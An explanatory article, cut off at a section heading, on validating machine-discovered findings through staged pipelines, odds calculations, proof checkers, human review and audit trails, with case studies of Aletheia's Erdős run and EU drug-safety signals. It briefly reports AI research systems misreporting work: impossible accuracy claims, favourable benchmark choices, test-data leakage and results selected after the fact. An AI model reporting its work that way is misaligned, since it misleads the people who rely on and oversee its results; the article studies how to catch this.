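# Validating Machine-Discovered Findings: Staged Promotion, Human Checkpoints and Audit Trails

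## What an automatically discovered finding is and why it needs checking

An automatically discovered finding is a claim made by an automated system. It may be about the world (this compound kills this bacterium), a dataset (these forty genes are more active in the patients), a program (this function crashes on an empty file) or mathematics (this inequality holds for every whole number). *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) traces such claims back to programs of the 1980s that rediscovered physical laws from data, and to Adam, a "robot scientist" of the 2000s that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran the experiments and interpreted the results. Systems built on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text and code) have recently increased the number and range of these claims, and now produce proofs, data analyses and whole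 research papers faster than specialists can read them. Validation means deciding which of these claims to accept.

### The basic terms

A *finding* is any such claim, good or bad. A *candidate* is a finding that has not yet passed every stage required for acceptance. The *base rate* is the share of candidates entering a pipeline that are true. The *catch rate* is the share of erroneous findings that a check detects. In studies where researchers plant errors, it is the share of planted errors detected. The *false pass rate* is the share of erroneous findings that a check lets through, which equals one minus the catch rate when the catch rate is measured on findings.

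For example, a budgeting app might read a year of card statements and flag 100 charges that a shop seems to have taken twice. Eighty are real double charges, so the base rate is 80%. The other 20 are separate purchases, such as two coffees bought at the same price on the same morning. Before writing to the bank, the account holder checks the receipts and identifies 15 of those 20. The catch rate is therefore 75% and the false pass rate is 25%. The bank receives 85 complaints, of which 5 (about 6%) are wrong.

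Now suppose an update makes the app flag more charges, 400 in total, of which the same 80 are real. The base rate has dropped to 20%. The account holder still catches 75% of the mistakes, or 240 out of 320, so 80 wrong complaints go out alongside the 80 right ones. Half of the complaints the bank receives are now wrong, even though the account holder checks as carefully as before.

If a check never rejects a true finding, the share of the findings it passes that are wrong is (1 − *b*)*f* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate of true findings and *f* is the false pass rate. Real checks do reject some true findings, which raises this share further. Deciding how far to trust the output therefore requires both the catch rate and the base rate, which can be low. In one screening of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open, 63 of 200 graded candidate solutions were correct.

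### Systems that produce findings

Language-model research agents have the widest range. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines one as a language-model system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. The model writes a command, other software runs it (a literature search, a simulation, a statistical test), the result goes back to the model, and the loop repeats until there is something to report. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes several such agents. Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, searched the literature for a possible treatment for a condition that causes vision loss, proposed experiments to test it and analysed the data. Carl, from the company Autoscience Institute, had three of four papers accepted at a conference whose reviewers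 did not know that an AI system had written them, though people had helped to varying degrees. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a newer agent whose interface lets scientists steer its hypotheses.

Proof-finding systems write mathematical arguments, some in ordinary mathematical prose and others as code for a proof assistant such as Lean, where a small checking program accepts or rejects each step. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had given him a proof for Erdős problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved on its own with no known earlier solution. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are closely related systems in which a language model writes many small programs and an automatic scorer keeps the best.

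In an automated laboratory, an algorithm chooses an experiment, robots mix and heat the ingredients, instruments measure the product, and the algorithm uses the measurement to pick the next recipe. Ding and colleagues mention a mobile robot chemist that searched for better photocatalysts by varying ten quantities at once, and A-Lab, which synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds. Physical experiments provide a test that an agent that only writes text lacks. But the measurements still need interpreting, and A-Lab's identification of its own products later drew scrutiny.

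Statistical detectors scan large datasets for entries that chance would rarely produce. They rely on a null model, which describes how the data would look if there were nothing to find. The program computes a score for each gene, drug or patch of sky and flags the entry if the null model would seldom yield a score so extreme. When no formula for the null model exists, researchers estimate it empirically. *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology* (Burger, 2026) gives the example of protein identification, where software matches measured spectra to amino acid sequences. Researchers also match the spectra to "decoy" sequences that should not be in the sample, and use the scores of those matches to estimate which scores chance alone would produce. A large scan can still flag many entries by chance. A test with a 5% threshold, run on 20,000 genes, will flag about 1,000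 even if none of them differs between the sick and the healthy.

### Ideas and evidence

Burger, a computational biologist at Grenoble Alpes University, asks how researchers can use generative AI without an undetected hallucination (a realistic-looking invention) becoming a false biological discovery. His answer depends on how they use the output. *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026), a news account of his argument, distinguishes ideas that somebody will later test in a real experiment from synthetic data that researchers use directly as evidence.

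In drug screening, a model produces ideas to test. Suppose it ranks a million molecules, and chemists make the top fifty and try them on cells. If the ranking was nonsense, most of the fifty fail. The laboratory has lost money and some months, and it may have missed a good molecule ranked near the bottom. Burger compares this to the damage from following a not-so-great student's mistaken hunch. The bad ranking does not lead to a false discovery, because the experiment on the cells does not depend on the model.

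Suppose instead that the model supplies measurements. It fills in missing protein levels for a third of the patients, or generates a comparison group so that the study can recruit fewer people. If it introduces a difference that the real patients do not have, that difference will show up as a result in the statistical test. The test cannot expose the error because the error is already in its input. Using a model to supply evidence is therefore more dangerous than using it to supply ideas, which still have to pass an independent test. This can happen without anyone inventing a whole dataset. Burger told Öz that the usual problem is real data that a generative step has distorted somewhere in a long computational workflow, where an investigator will have trouble noticing the distortion.

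Not every use of generated data is dangerous. Burger thinks it tolerable to let a model generate null data, because hallucinations there should mostly make the null more varied, which would lead researchers to miss real effects rather than report false ones. He assumes that the generated data are not obviously biased; null data more uniform than reality would make ordinary noise look significant. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, a study of 12 large datasets, also offers some reassurance. Hallucinations could be very common in the synthetic versions, yet in most cases a higher rate of them did not make prognostic models less accurate. That result concerns average predictive performance, however, and a claim that one particular effect exists is more fragile because a single spurious pattern can be enough to create it.

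An output can also start as an idea and later be used as evidence. A laboratory might use a predicted protein structure as an idea for choosing an experiment. The same structure becomes evidence when somebody cites the predicted position of a drug molecule as a reason to think the drug works. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) cites an analysis of 74 receptor structures in which AlphaFold 3, a widely used structure predictor, captured the overall architecture but often misplaced the molecule bound to it. The paper also notes that predictions vastly outnumber the experiments available to test them. Many predictions will therefore never be tested, and people may start to rely on them anyway.

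### Four ways a finding can fail

"Wrong" covers several faults, and a check that is good at one can be useless against another.

- The finding is false. Undark reports that The AI Scientist-v2, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI, gave accuracies of 95% and sometimes 100% on a task where researchers had deliberately added noise to the data, which made such scores impossible.
- The finding is true but answers the wrong question. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a theorem in kinetic theory that Lean accepted and that held only trivially, because the class of functions it referred to contained nothing but the zero function.
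- The finding is true but already known. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten Erdős problems, not previously marked as solved, for which the model located published solutions; a "new" proof of any of them would have been a rediscovery.
- The finding is true, or may well be, but the work reported does not support it. Gusev and Bernal Neira's own agents withdrew a set of certified bounds after an audit showed that the checking program had accepted invalid steps, although nobody showed any of the bounds to be false.

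Unsupported numbers are easy to mistake for fabricated ones. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numerical claims in 18 papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the numbers without proper support were in the agent's own files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A simple search for the number would have passed 87–95% of these misattributed values. Someone has to trace such a claim to find out whether it is also false, since the right run might have given nearly the same number.

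Problem 728 shows how hard it can be to rule out a failure. Its original wording is ambiguous, and according to *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026), Aristotle's proof settles a strengthened version that people take to be what Erdős meant. A forum participant with a strong record of finding earlier solutions searched for one and found none. This is decent evidence that the proof is new, but no search can show that an earlier solution does not exist.

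Flaws in automated research are often not visible in the finished paper. *The Age of AI Agents* describes how an evaluation of two open-source AI scientist systems found favourable choices of benchmark, test data leaking into training, misused metrics and results selected after the fact. The evaluators needed the logs and code to see these faults, which is the basic reason to keep audit trails.

### The verification bottleneck

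Experts could deal with all of this if they had time to check every candidate, but they do not. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that models generate hypotheses rapidly, while experts still evaluate them slowly and by hand.

Gusev and Bernal Neira, both at Purdue University, ran into this problem in 2026, when they gave swarms of ordinary coding agents a scope, a collection of papers and an instruction to keep making progress. The subscriptions cost 800 dollars a month, though they estimate that the first four weeks of usage would have cost more than 15,000 dollars at metered prices. Within weeks they had 45 potential papers and 8 proposed programmes of experiments. If each of these 53 items took three working days to check, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months. The three days are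 an assumption and nobody has carried out the full review, but the pair think the estimate is more likely too low than too high.

OpenAI has since done something similar on a larger scale. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts in October 2026, and that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, and that it revised 14 others. Researchers said validating the whole release could take years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics*.

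Generating a finding can be expensive and still take less time than human review. Gusev and Bernal Neira quote an outside estimate of several million to about ten million dollars, at list prices, for the run in which OpenAI's agents produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The run took 88 hours, and formalising and checking the proof in Lean took another 17. Independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report later that month.

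The supply of expert attention shows no sign of growing to match. TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale* mentions a biomedical researcher at the University of Namur who gets up to about twenty invitations a day and turns down as many as 90% of them. arXiv, the largest preprint server, has decided to cap individual submissions. Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, discusses this decision in the context of a rise in low-quality, AI-assisted output. Checking also takes up some of the time that AI saves. In a survey of 637 scientists that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that saved time checking its output.

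How much checking slows discovery depends on the field. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate solution can take almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. It also depends on what a system's developers release. Of the 24 runnable research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with code but only 38% with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

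Machines can check findings as well as generate them. Agents found every error that Gusev and Bernal Neira know of in their material, including the major ones, before any person had looked. But they had not done an independent human review of the same material, so this does not show how much the agents missed. *AI for Auto-Research* (May 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that AI systems are better at producing research outputs than at verifying them.

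An expert whose queue grows fourfold can leave most of it unread or give each item a quarter of the time. Less time per item probably means a lower catch rate, and in the card-statement example even an unchanged catch rate was not enough once the base rate had fallen. A validation pipeline tries to save expert time for the questions that cheaper checks cannot settle. Its parts, in the order of the sections that follow, are:

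1. Stages, with a *promotion* between them: the recorded decision to move a finding to a higher status because it met a stated criterion.
2. *Automated checks*, which run without human judgement: a proof checker, a test suite, or a model acting as reviewer.
3. *Corroboration*, meaning support from a second source whose errors are not tied to those of the first.
4. *Human checkpoints*, where a finding cannot advance until a person has decided on it, and *sign-off*, a named person's recorded statement that the finding met a stated standard. The evidence on how many errors human reviewers catch belongs here.
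5. The *audit trail*, a time-ordered, tamper-evident record of who or what did what to a finding, and why. It preserves the finding's *provenance*, the chain linking a claim to the data, code, sources and decisions that produced it.
6. *Demotion*, the recorded decision to move a finding to a lower status, up to full withdrawal.

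## Moving findings through stages

A validation pipeline is a series of stages. A stage is one test together with the rules for acting on its result, and whoever sets it up has to specify five things:

- the *entry status*: what a finding must already have passed before it gets here;
- the *test*: what the checker does with the finding;
- the *pass criterion*: the result that counts as a pass, preferably written down before anyone sees a result;
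- the *decider*: the program, person or committee that applies the criterion;
- the *outcomes*: promote the finding, reject it, return it to its producer for repair, or hold it at its present status until more evidence arrives.

Suppose a bug-hunting tool claims that a photo editor crashes on a certain file. The claim enters the pipeline with the status "reported". A script opens the file ten times on a clean copy of the editor. If the editor crashes at least once, the script promotes the claim to "reproduced" and a developer has to read it. If the file opens normally all ten times, the script rejects the claim. If the tool forgot to attach the file, the script returns the claim to the tool. If the crash supposedly needs a graphics card that the team does not own, the claim goes on hold. A pipeline that could only accept or reject claims would have to misclassify the claim in the last two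 cases, because nobody has tested it yet.

Returning a finding for revision gives its producer another try, which can weaken the test. Suppose a check passes 20% of false claims, and each revised version of a false claim has an independent 20% chance of passing. After five versions, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The real chance is lower when revisions fix the mistake, and higher when the producer learns from the feedback what the checker overlooks. So a stage that allows returns needs a limit on them, and the team should measure how often false claims pass after all the allowed revisions.

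Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, contains a loop of this kind. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that writes a solution, a verifier that checks it in ordinary mathematical language, and a reviser that repairs it. The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the agent reaches a preset limit on attempts. The verifier is separate because the underlying model could often recognise flaws it had missed while writing, once its own long chain of reasoning was no longer in its context.

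A finding's status should name the test it passed. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of machine-checked mathematics, points out that acceptance by a proof checker, a faithful statement of the intended problem and originality each need separate evidence. "Verified" could mean any of them. A label such as "Lean accepts the proof; nobody has compared the statement with the original problem" is clumsier, but readers know what is left to do. Such labels matter most when findings of mixed status are published together. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that about half of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI published in October 2026 were unverified at release.

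### Promotion, ranking and confidence scores

A ranking orders findings, and a confidence score gives each one a number. Both can help in deciding whether to promote a finding, but neither is itself a promotion.

A high rank does not show that a finding is true, because something will rank first even if every candidate on the list is false. Chemists who test the fifty top-ranked molecules out of a million are using the ranking to decide how to spend their budget, before they have reached any conclusion about the molecules. A finding's rank can also change when other candidates join the list, even though the evidence for the finding has not changed.

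A finding is promoted on its score only when someone sets a threshold and records that the finding met it. Without that record, a finding's status can change just because the model was updated. If the threshold is 0.90 and the new model raises an old finding's score from 0.88 to 0.91, the finding now passes without any new evidence. Checking whether nine in ten findings with a score of 0.90 are true requires a set of findings with known answers.

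The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the urgency of a safety *signal* separately from the evidence for it. A signal is information suggesting that a medicine may cause a harm not previously linked to it, or that a known harm has changed. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines validation as a judgement about whether the evidence justifies further analysis. Prioritisation continues throughout the process and is based on how much harm the signal would imply for patients if it were real. A weakly supported signal of liver failure in a widely used medicine could therefore be examined first and still fail validation.

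### How the odds change from stage to stage

The effect of a stage on the share of true findings depends on two rates. Let *t* be the share of true findings that it passes and *f* its false pass rate. The stage multiplies the number of true findings by *t* and the number of false ones by *f*, so it multiplies the odds (the number of true findings divided by the number of false ones) by *t*/*f*. For a whole pipeline,

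posterior odds = prior odds × (*t*₁/*f*₁) × (*t*₂/*f*₂) × …

where the prior odds are *b*/(1 − *b*) for a base rate *b*. To turn odds back into a share, divide them by one plus the odds.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 candidates, 50 are true. An automated check passes 95% of the true candidates and 20% of the false ones. Corroboration by a second source then passes 90% of the remaining true candidates and 10% of the remaining false ones. Finally, a human reviewer passes 95% of the remaining true findings and catches either 30% or 70% of the false ones.

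| Status | True | False | Odds | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At entry | 50 | 950 | 0.05 | 5% |
| After the automated check | 48 | 190 | 0.25 | 20% |
| After corroboration | 43 | 19 | 2.25 | 69% |
| After a reviewer who catches 30% | 41 | 13 | 3.05 | 75% |
| After a reviewer who catches 70% | 41 | 6 | 7.1 | 88% |

The automated check multiplies the odds that a finding is true by 4.75, and corroboration multiplies them by 9. The weaker reviewer multiplies them by only 1.36 and the stronger one by about 3.2. Only controlled tests of reviewers can show which of the two is more realistic. For 95% of the findings that pass review to be true, the reviewer in this example would have to catch about 89% of the false findings.

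The pipeline still needs both the earlier stages and a good reviewer. If the stronger reviewer had checked all 1,000 candidates alone, with the same accuracy, about 48 true and 285 false findings would have passed, which is 14% true. With the two earlier stages in place, the reviewer reads only 62 findings. However, the pipeline loses about 9 of the 50 true findings, and every added stage loses a few more.

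As with the card statements, when the base rate is lower, a smaller share of the findings that pass the same checks are true. If only 5 of the 1,000 findings are true, only about 18% of those that reach the reviewer are true, and about 40% of those the stronger reviewer accepts.

The formula assumes that the stages' errors are independent, but a false finding that has passed the automated check is often more likely than other false findings to be corroborated by the second source. If corroboration passed half of the 190 false findings that reached it, rather than a tenth, the share of true findings after that stage would be 31% instead of 69%. Multiplying the rates still works when errors are related, provided that each *t* and *f* is measured on findings that have already passed the earlier stages. Rates that a vendor measured on unfiltered findings don't meet this condition.

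Every stage also has to use the same definition of "true", because correct proofs, proofs of the intended problem and new proofs have different base rates.

### The order of the checks

Most pipelines put cheap checks first, and the reason is easy to calculate. Suppose a finding has to pass both check A and check B. A costs *c*ᴬ per finding and passes a share *p*ᴬ of all candidates, and likewise for B. Running A first costs *c*ᴬ + *p*ᴬ*c*ᴮ per candidate on average, because only the survivors go on to B. Running B first costs *c*ᴮ + *p*ᴮ*c*ᴬ. A little rearranging gives the rule: A should go first if

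*c*ᴬ/(1 − *p*ᴬ) < *c*ᴮ/(1 − *p*ᴮ).

Each side is the cost of one rejection. In the example above, the automated check rejects 76% of the candidates. The stronger reviewer would reject 67% of the same unfiltered candidates. If the automated check costs 1 unit and the reviewer 100, running the automated check first costs about 25 units per candidate, compared with about 100 if the reviewer goes first. The same findings survive either way, as long as the order doesn't change the verdict of either check.

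A check belongs early in the sequence if it uses few resources for each finding it rejects. A formatting test that uses 1 unit per finding and rejects one finding in 200 uses 200 units per rejection, compared with about 150 for the reviewer. It should come after the reviewer or perhaps be removed.

The calculation leaves out the harm done by waiting and by wrong rejections. When either is large, cheapest-first can be the wrong policy. Both problems come up in drug safety. Under the guideline's procedure for emerging safety issues, a company that learns of a problem serious enough to need urgent action must notify the authorities within three working days instead of following the usual sequence. The guideline also asks companies not to use this route for less urgent matters, since routine reports would slow it down.

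Statistical screening can filter millions of reports with little effort, but it may wrongly reject a rare and very serious reaction that produces too few reports to stand out. EMA's *Signal management* describes one remedy, a list of "designated medical events", which are conditions that are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. Reports of these get attention whether or not they meet the statistical criteria. All other reports still go through the statistical filter first.

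A third ordering mistake is to check carefully that an answer is right before checking that it answers the right question. The best-documented example comes from Aletheia.

### 700 Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains an online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős. "Open" in this database means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, a Google DeepMind team ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that then had this label. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually frank account of what went wrong. The numbers below come from that paper unless another source is named.

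The first stage was Aletheia's own verifier, which let through 212 responses as potentially correct, about 30% of the 700. This stage made the project possible because the team could not have read answers to all of the problems.

Human mathematicians then graded the 212. Most were working outside their area of expertise, and the team asked them to grade quickly, even if that made their judgements noisier. They narrowed the pool to 27. Domain experts on the team vetted those 27 carefully and consulted outside experts when a solution was correct but might not be new.

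In the final tally, 12 of the 212 responses were too ambiguous to grade, for instance because the question itself was open-ended. The other 200 came out like this:

| Grade | Responses | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Of these, correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of the answers that the verifier had approved were wrong. But the more surprising loss is the drop from 63 to 13. Fifty responses were valid mathematics about a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, and many of these were trivial. (At least 36 of the 63 technically correct answers cannot have been among the 27 that went to the experts, so the quick graders must have been setting answers aside for missing the point as well as for being wrong.)

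Most of the misreadings came from terminology, though some came from errors in the database or in Erdős's own papers. Bloom's site includes explanations of its conventions, but nobody had given them to Aletheia, so it would interpret a technical term in a valid sense that differed from the site's. "Convolution", for example, can refer to two different operations. A stage that compared each problem statement with the site's conventions before the run would probably have taken little effort, and would have saved the graders from checking proofs of the wrong theorem.

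Checking the wording against the written source would not have caught every misstated problem. Aletheia found a correct solution to problem 75 as the database worded it, and that version was not trivial. The database had copied the wording accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then explained that Erdős had misstated the problem there.

The team then searched the literature for the thirteen remaining problems, which turned out to be the longest and hardest step. Five already had published solutions, which Aletheia had located. Aletheia had solved three more by itself, but the team later found earlier solutions in print. One of those three, problem 1089, had been answered in passing in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have noticed that they were solving an Erdős problem. The other five had no known earlier solution, and Aletheia had solved two of them in full and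 three in part.

This count of five was once nine. It fell as the team searched the literature and again after outside experts saw the solutions, but never because of a mathematical error. All of this happened before publication, so the team rejected these findings at a late stage and did not have to withdraw any. Even five may have been too high. In its February 2026 paper on Aletheia, the team counts four, as does Liu. The February list omits problem 935, and the team had already said in its January write-up that experts would certainly know the argument for it.

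The team also checked Aletheia's logs to make sure that the three rediscovered solutions were not copied from the published ones. This check can rule out that the agent looked up a solution during the run, but not that the model reproduced one from its training data without identifying the source, a risk that Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". The highest status a finding can earn at a novelty stage is therefore something like "no earlier solution known", and Feng and colleagues treat their classification as an upper bound on novelty.

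Several of the surviving responses also needed repairs. For problem 652, Aletheia relied on a theorem that nobody could find in the paper it cited. A similar theorem with different exponents existed elsewhere, and the argument worked once the team used those exponents. For problems 654 and 1040, Aletheia gave one correct answer and one incorrect one, and the team kept only the correct one. Passing or failing each response as a whole would have lost these results or let in the errors, so it makes sense to split a compound finding into separate claims before testing it.

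#### What happened to the other 488?

These figures only partly measure the verifier's performance. Of the approved answers that people could grade, 31.5% were technically correct. But the team graded only answers the verifier had approved, so we don't know how many correct answers it rejected on the 488 problems where it approved nothing.

We can estimate the gap by counting each of the 488 as one rejected answer, although this is a simplification because the agent could make several attempts at a problem. If 1% of the rejected answers were technically correct, the verifier discarded about 5 technically correct answers and passed 93% of them overall. If 10% were, it discarded about 49 and passed only 56%. The false pass rate would barely change, from 22% to 24%. Under this assumption, the study constrains the false pass rate in the odds formula quite well but leaves the pass rate for technically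 correct answers very uncertain.

Feng and colleagues list six more problems, including the ambiguously worded problem 728, that other AI systems solved after Aletheia's run and before the paper was written. Aletheia evidently had no accepted solution to any of them. Its verifier may have rejected a good answer, or its generator may never have produced one, and these two failures would require opposite changes to the system.

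A little more work would have narrowed this down. If graders had drawn 50 of the 488 rejected answers at random and found none correct, the team could have said with 95% confidence that at most about 6% of the rejected answers, or some 29, were correct. That limit is still loose, but it is far better than having none. The same check works for any stage, including this study's quick human grading, which may also have thrown out good answers.

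These results don't show how well current systems perform, because the run dates from December 2025 and the models have improved a great deal since. The way the experts divided their effort is still relevant, though. They spent less of it checking whether the proofs were valid than working out what the problems meant and whether someone had already solved them. Feng and colleagues add that formal verification in a language such as Lean would not have helped with interpreting the problems or finding earlier solutions.

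### Drug-safety signals in the European Union

The Erdős team devised its stages as it worked. EMA's procedure for drug-safety signals also deals with far more candidates than experts can investigate, but it has written definitions, named decision-makers and deadlines.

The data come from EudraVigilance, a database of suspected side effects that held more than 31 million reports on nearly 18 million patient cases at the end of 2025. Software turns the reports into regular statistical summaries for each active substance, and assessors look through these for drugs and events that occur together suspiciously often. The guideline explicitly leaves the decision to assessors, who may set aside a statistically unusual pair or pursue one that the statistics did not flag.

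A signal then goes through the steps below. In the later steps, "the committee" is the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), and the rapporteur is the member in charge of a particular medicine. EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) sets out who currently does what.

| Step | Decider | Question | Status if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | EMA, a member state or the company | Does anything suggest a new or changed risk? | No signal |
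| Validation | Whoever detected the signal or first learned of it | Is there enough evidence of a possible link to justify further analysis? | Non-validated |
| Confirmation | The rapporteur or the responsible member state, within 30 days | Does the PRAC need to analyse it? | Non-confirmed |
| Analysis and prioritisation | PRAC | Does it need a full assessment, and how soon? | Routine monitoring |
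| Assessment | PRAC | Taking all the data together, is there a new or changed risk? | Refuted |

Validation looks at whether the side effect is already in the product information, how strong the evidence is, and how much it matters clinically. Strong evidence might be a reaction that starts soon after the first dose, stops when the patient stops taking the drug, and returns when they resume it. Despite its name, a confirmed signal is only one that the committee should look at, and the guideline warns that confirmation does not mean the drug caused the harm.

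For a full assessment, the committee typically gives the company two months to supply data, then takes 60 days to assess them. The assessment can lead to routine monitoring alone, a request for more data, a change to the product information, or a *referral*, which is a formal EU-level review of the medicine.

EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) has the latest counts. EMA's own team reviewed 1,201 potential signals that year, mostly from the database, with about a quarter from the scientific literature:

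| Result of EMA's review, 2025 | Potential signals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not validated | 894 | 74.4% |
| Monitored | 99 | 8.2% |
| Still under review | 175 | 14.6% |
| Passed on and assessed by the PRAC | 33 | 2.7% |

Member states contributed another 27, so the PRAC assessed 60 confirmed signals. It recommended changing the product information for 26 and routine monitoring for 12. One, about elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a live chikungunya vaccine, led to a referral. The assessments of the other 21 were unfinished at the end of the year.

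Of the 39 signals with an outcome, 27 (69%) led to some action. The match with the 69% in the worked example is a coincidence. If action is a fair sign that a signal was real, the earlier steps greatly raised the share of real signals, which was presumably very low at the start. The 21 unfinished cases could raise or lower the 69% figure. The actions also vary widely in importance. For example, one of the 26 changes concerned eyelash growth in people taking the cancer drug afatinib.

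EMA's "monitored" status is the *hold* outcome under another name, and the Erdős study had no real equivalent. In 2025, 99 potential signals were neither dismissed nor promoted, three times as many as went on to the committee. The negative statuses ("non-validated", "non-confirmed" and "refuted") are also provisional. Each is qualified as applying at that point in time, so a signal can come back when more reports arrive. This suits a field where evidence accumulates by itself, unlike mathematics, where a rejected proof does not become stronger over time.

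Neither pipeline shows how many of the candidates it rejected were real. The annual counts give the number of candidates removed at each step, but not how many of the 894 unvalidated signals later turned out to be real. The stages are also sometimes less separate than they appear in the table. When a medicine is authorised only nationally and no lead member state has been appointed, the same authority validates and confirms a signal, so the second decision probably adds little.

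EMA also tried another source of candidates and dropped it. From February 2018, companies whose active substances were on a pilot list had to screen EudraVigilance and report the signals they validated. By the end of 2025, regulators had received 61 stand-alone notifications from these companies. They considered 13 valid, and one went to the PRAC, in 2023. The European Commission changed the rules in 2025 in light of this experience. Companies must still monitor the database and use it in their own safety work, but they no longer have to report each validated signal in a stand-alone notification.

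## What automated checks can and cannot establish

Automated checks take little enough computation to run on every candidate, but passing some checks establishes much more than passing others. When the proof assistant Lean accepts a proof, the theorem in the file follows from the axioms unless Lean has a bug. A high score from a language model is weaker evidence that a paper is correct, because the paper may only resemble others that such models score highly. The table lists five kinds of check, starting with the one that establishes the most.

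| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checking | The stated theorem follows from the axioms | Whether it is the intended theorem, and whether it is new |
| Re-running code | The code turns the data into the reported result | Whether the code and data suit the claim |
| Statistical test with error control | The result would be rare if the null model were right | Whether the null model is right, whether every test was counted, and what caused the effect |
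| Rule-based check of a manuscript | The manuscript or its records have a required feature | Whether the content is true |
| Review by a language model | The model's score exceeded a threshold | Almost everything, until someone measures how many errors the model catches |

### Formal proof

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematics. A Lean file contains a statement and a proof, and the statement relies on definitions that mostly come from Mathlib, a large shared library. Authors usually give short commands, such as "simplify this" or "argue by induction", which Lean expands into a complete step-by-step proof. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against a fixed set of rules and rejects the proof if a faulty command has produced an invalid step. The check is therefore as reliable for a proof from an unreliable model as for one from a careful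 mathematician, because it depends only on the kernel being correct.

Lean's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, because the answer has to be a natural number. Suppose a student uses natural numbers to state that *a* − *b* = 0 only when *a* = *b*, and asks an AI system to prove or disprove it. The system can disprove it with *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, and Lean will correctly accept the disproof, even though the claim is true in ordinary arithmetic.

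The wording of Erdős problem 728 was ambiguous. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Lean accepted two different proofs within days. The first resolved only one reading of the problem, and forum participants agreed that it was a partial result. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to the reading they had settled on, and Aristotle produced a formal proof of it on 6 January. Both proofs were valid in Lean, so only the discussion among people could establish that the second one answered the question.

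Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, moved this human judgement to the start. Bloom chose the benchmark's 68 conjectures from 652 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. An open library already had Lean statements for 48 of the problems, and where it had several versions, Bloom picked the one that best represented the problem. An automated pipeline translated the other 17 into Lean, and Bloom compared each translation with the original. He had to do this only once, although five models then attempted every conjecture, and nobody had to read the failed attempts.

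A program called Comparator makes the final decision. It accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the approved statement, uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and passes a fresh check by Lean's kernel. Each model had one attempt and a budget of $300 per conjecture. GPT-6 Astra, which was tested before its release, resolved two, and none of the other four models resolved any.

The two passes are much stronger evidence than the 66 failures. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it, especially if the argument needs standard results that Mathlib lacks. Luck also affects whether an attempt succeeds. Astra resolved three more conjectures in further attempts, some with larger budgets, but two of them in only one attempt out of three. In the odds formula, Comparator's false pass rate is close to zero for the stated conjecture, but the share of correct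 arguments that pass is unknown.

Without that kind of preparation, somebody has to work out afterwards what the proofs have settled. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and their variants. The agent resolved nine statements from seven problems but settled only four of those problems unambiguously. It resolved a variant of problem 138 and two of the three parts of problem 12. Problem 741 concerns the "density" of a set of numbers, which has several definitions. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and the question is still open under a third.

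A formal proof also establishes only its exact statement. Problem 74, one of the two that Astra resolved, is about graphs in which any *n* points can be coloured with two colours after removing at most *f*(*n*) edges. The formal theorem establishes that, for some slowly growing *f*, three colours are enough for the whole graph. Bloom thinks the argument works for a specific function, roughly log *n* / log log *n*. The formal theorem doesn't include this stronger claim, which rests on his informal reading.

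#### OpenAI's two releases

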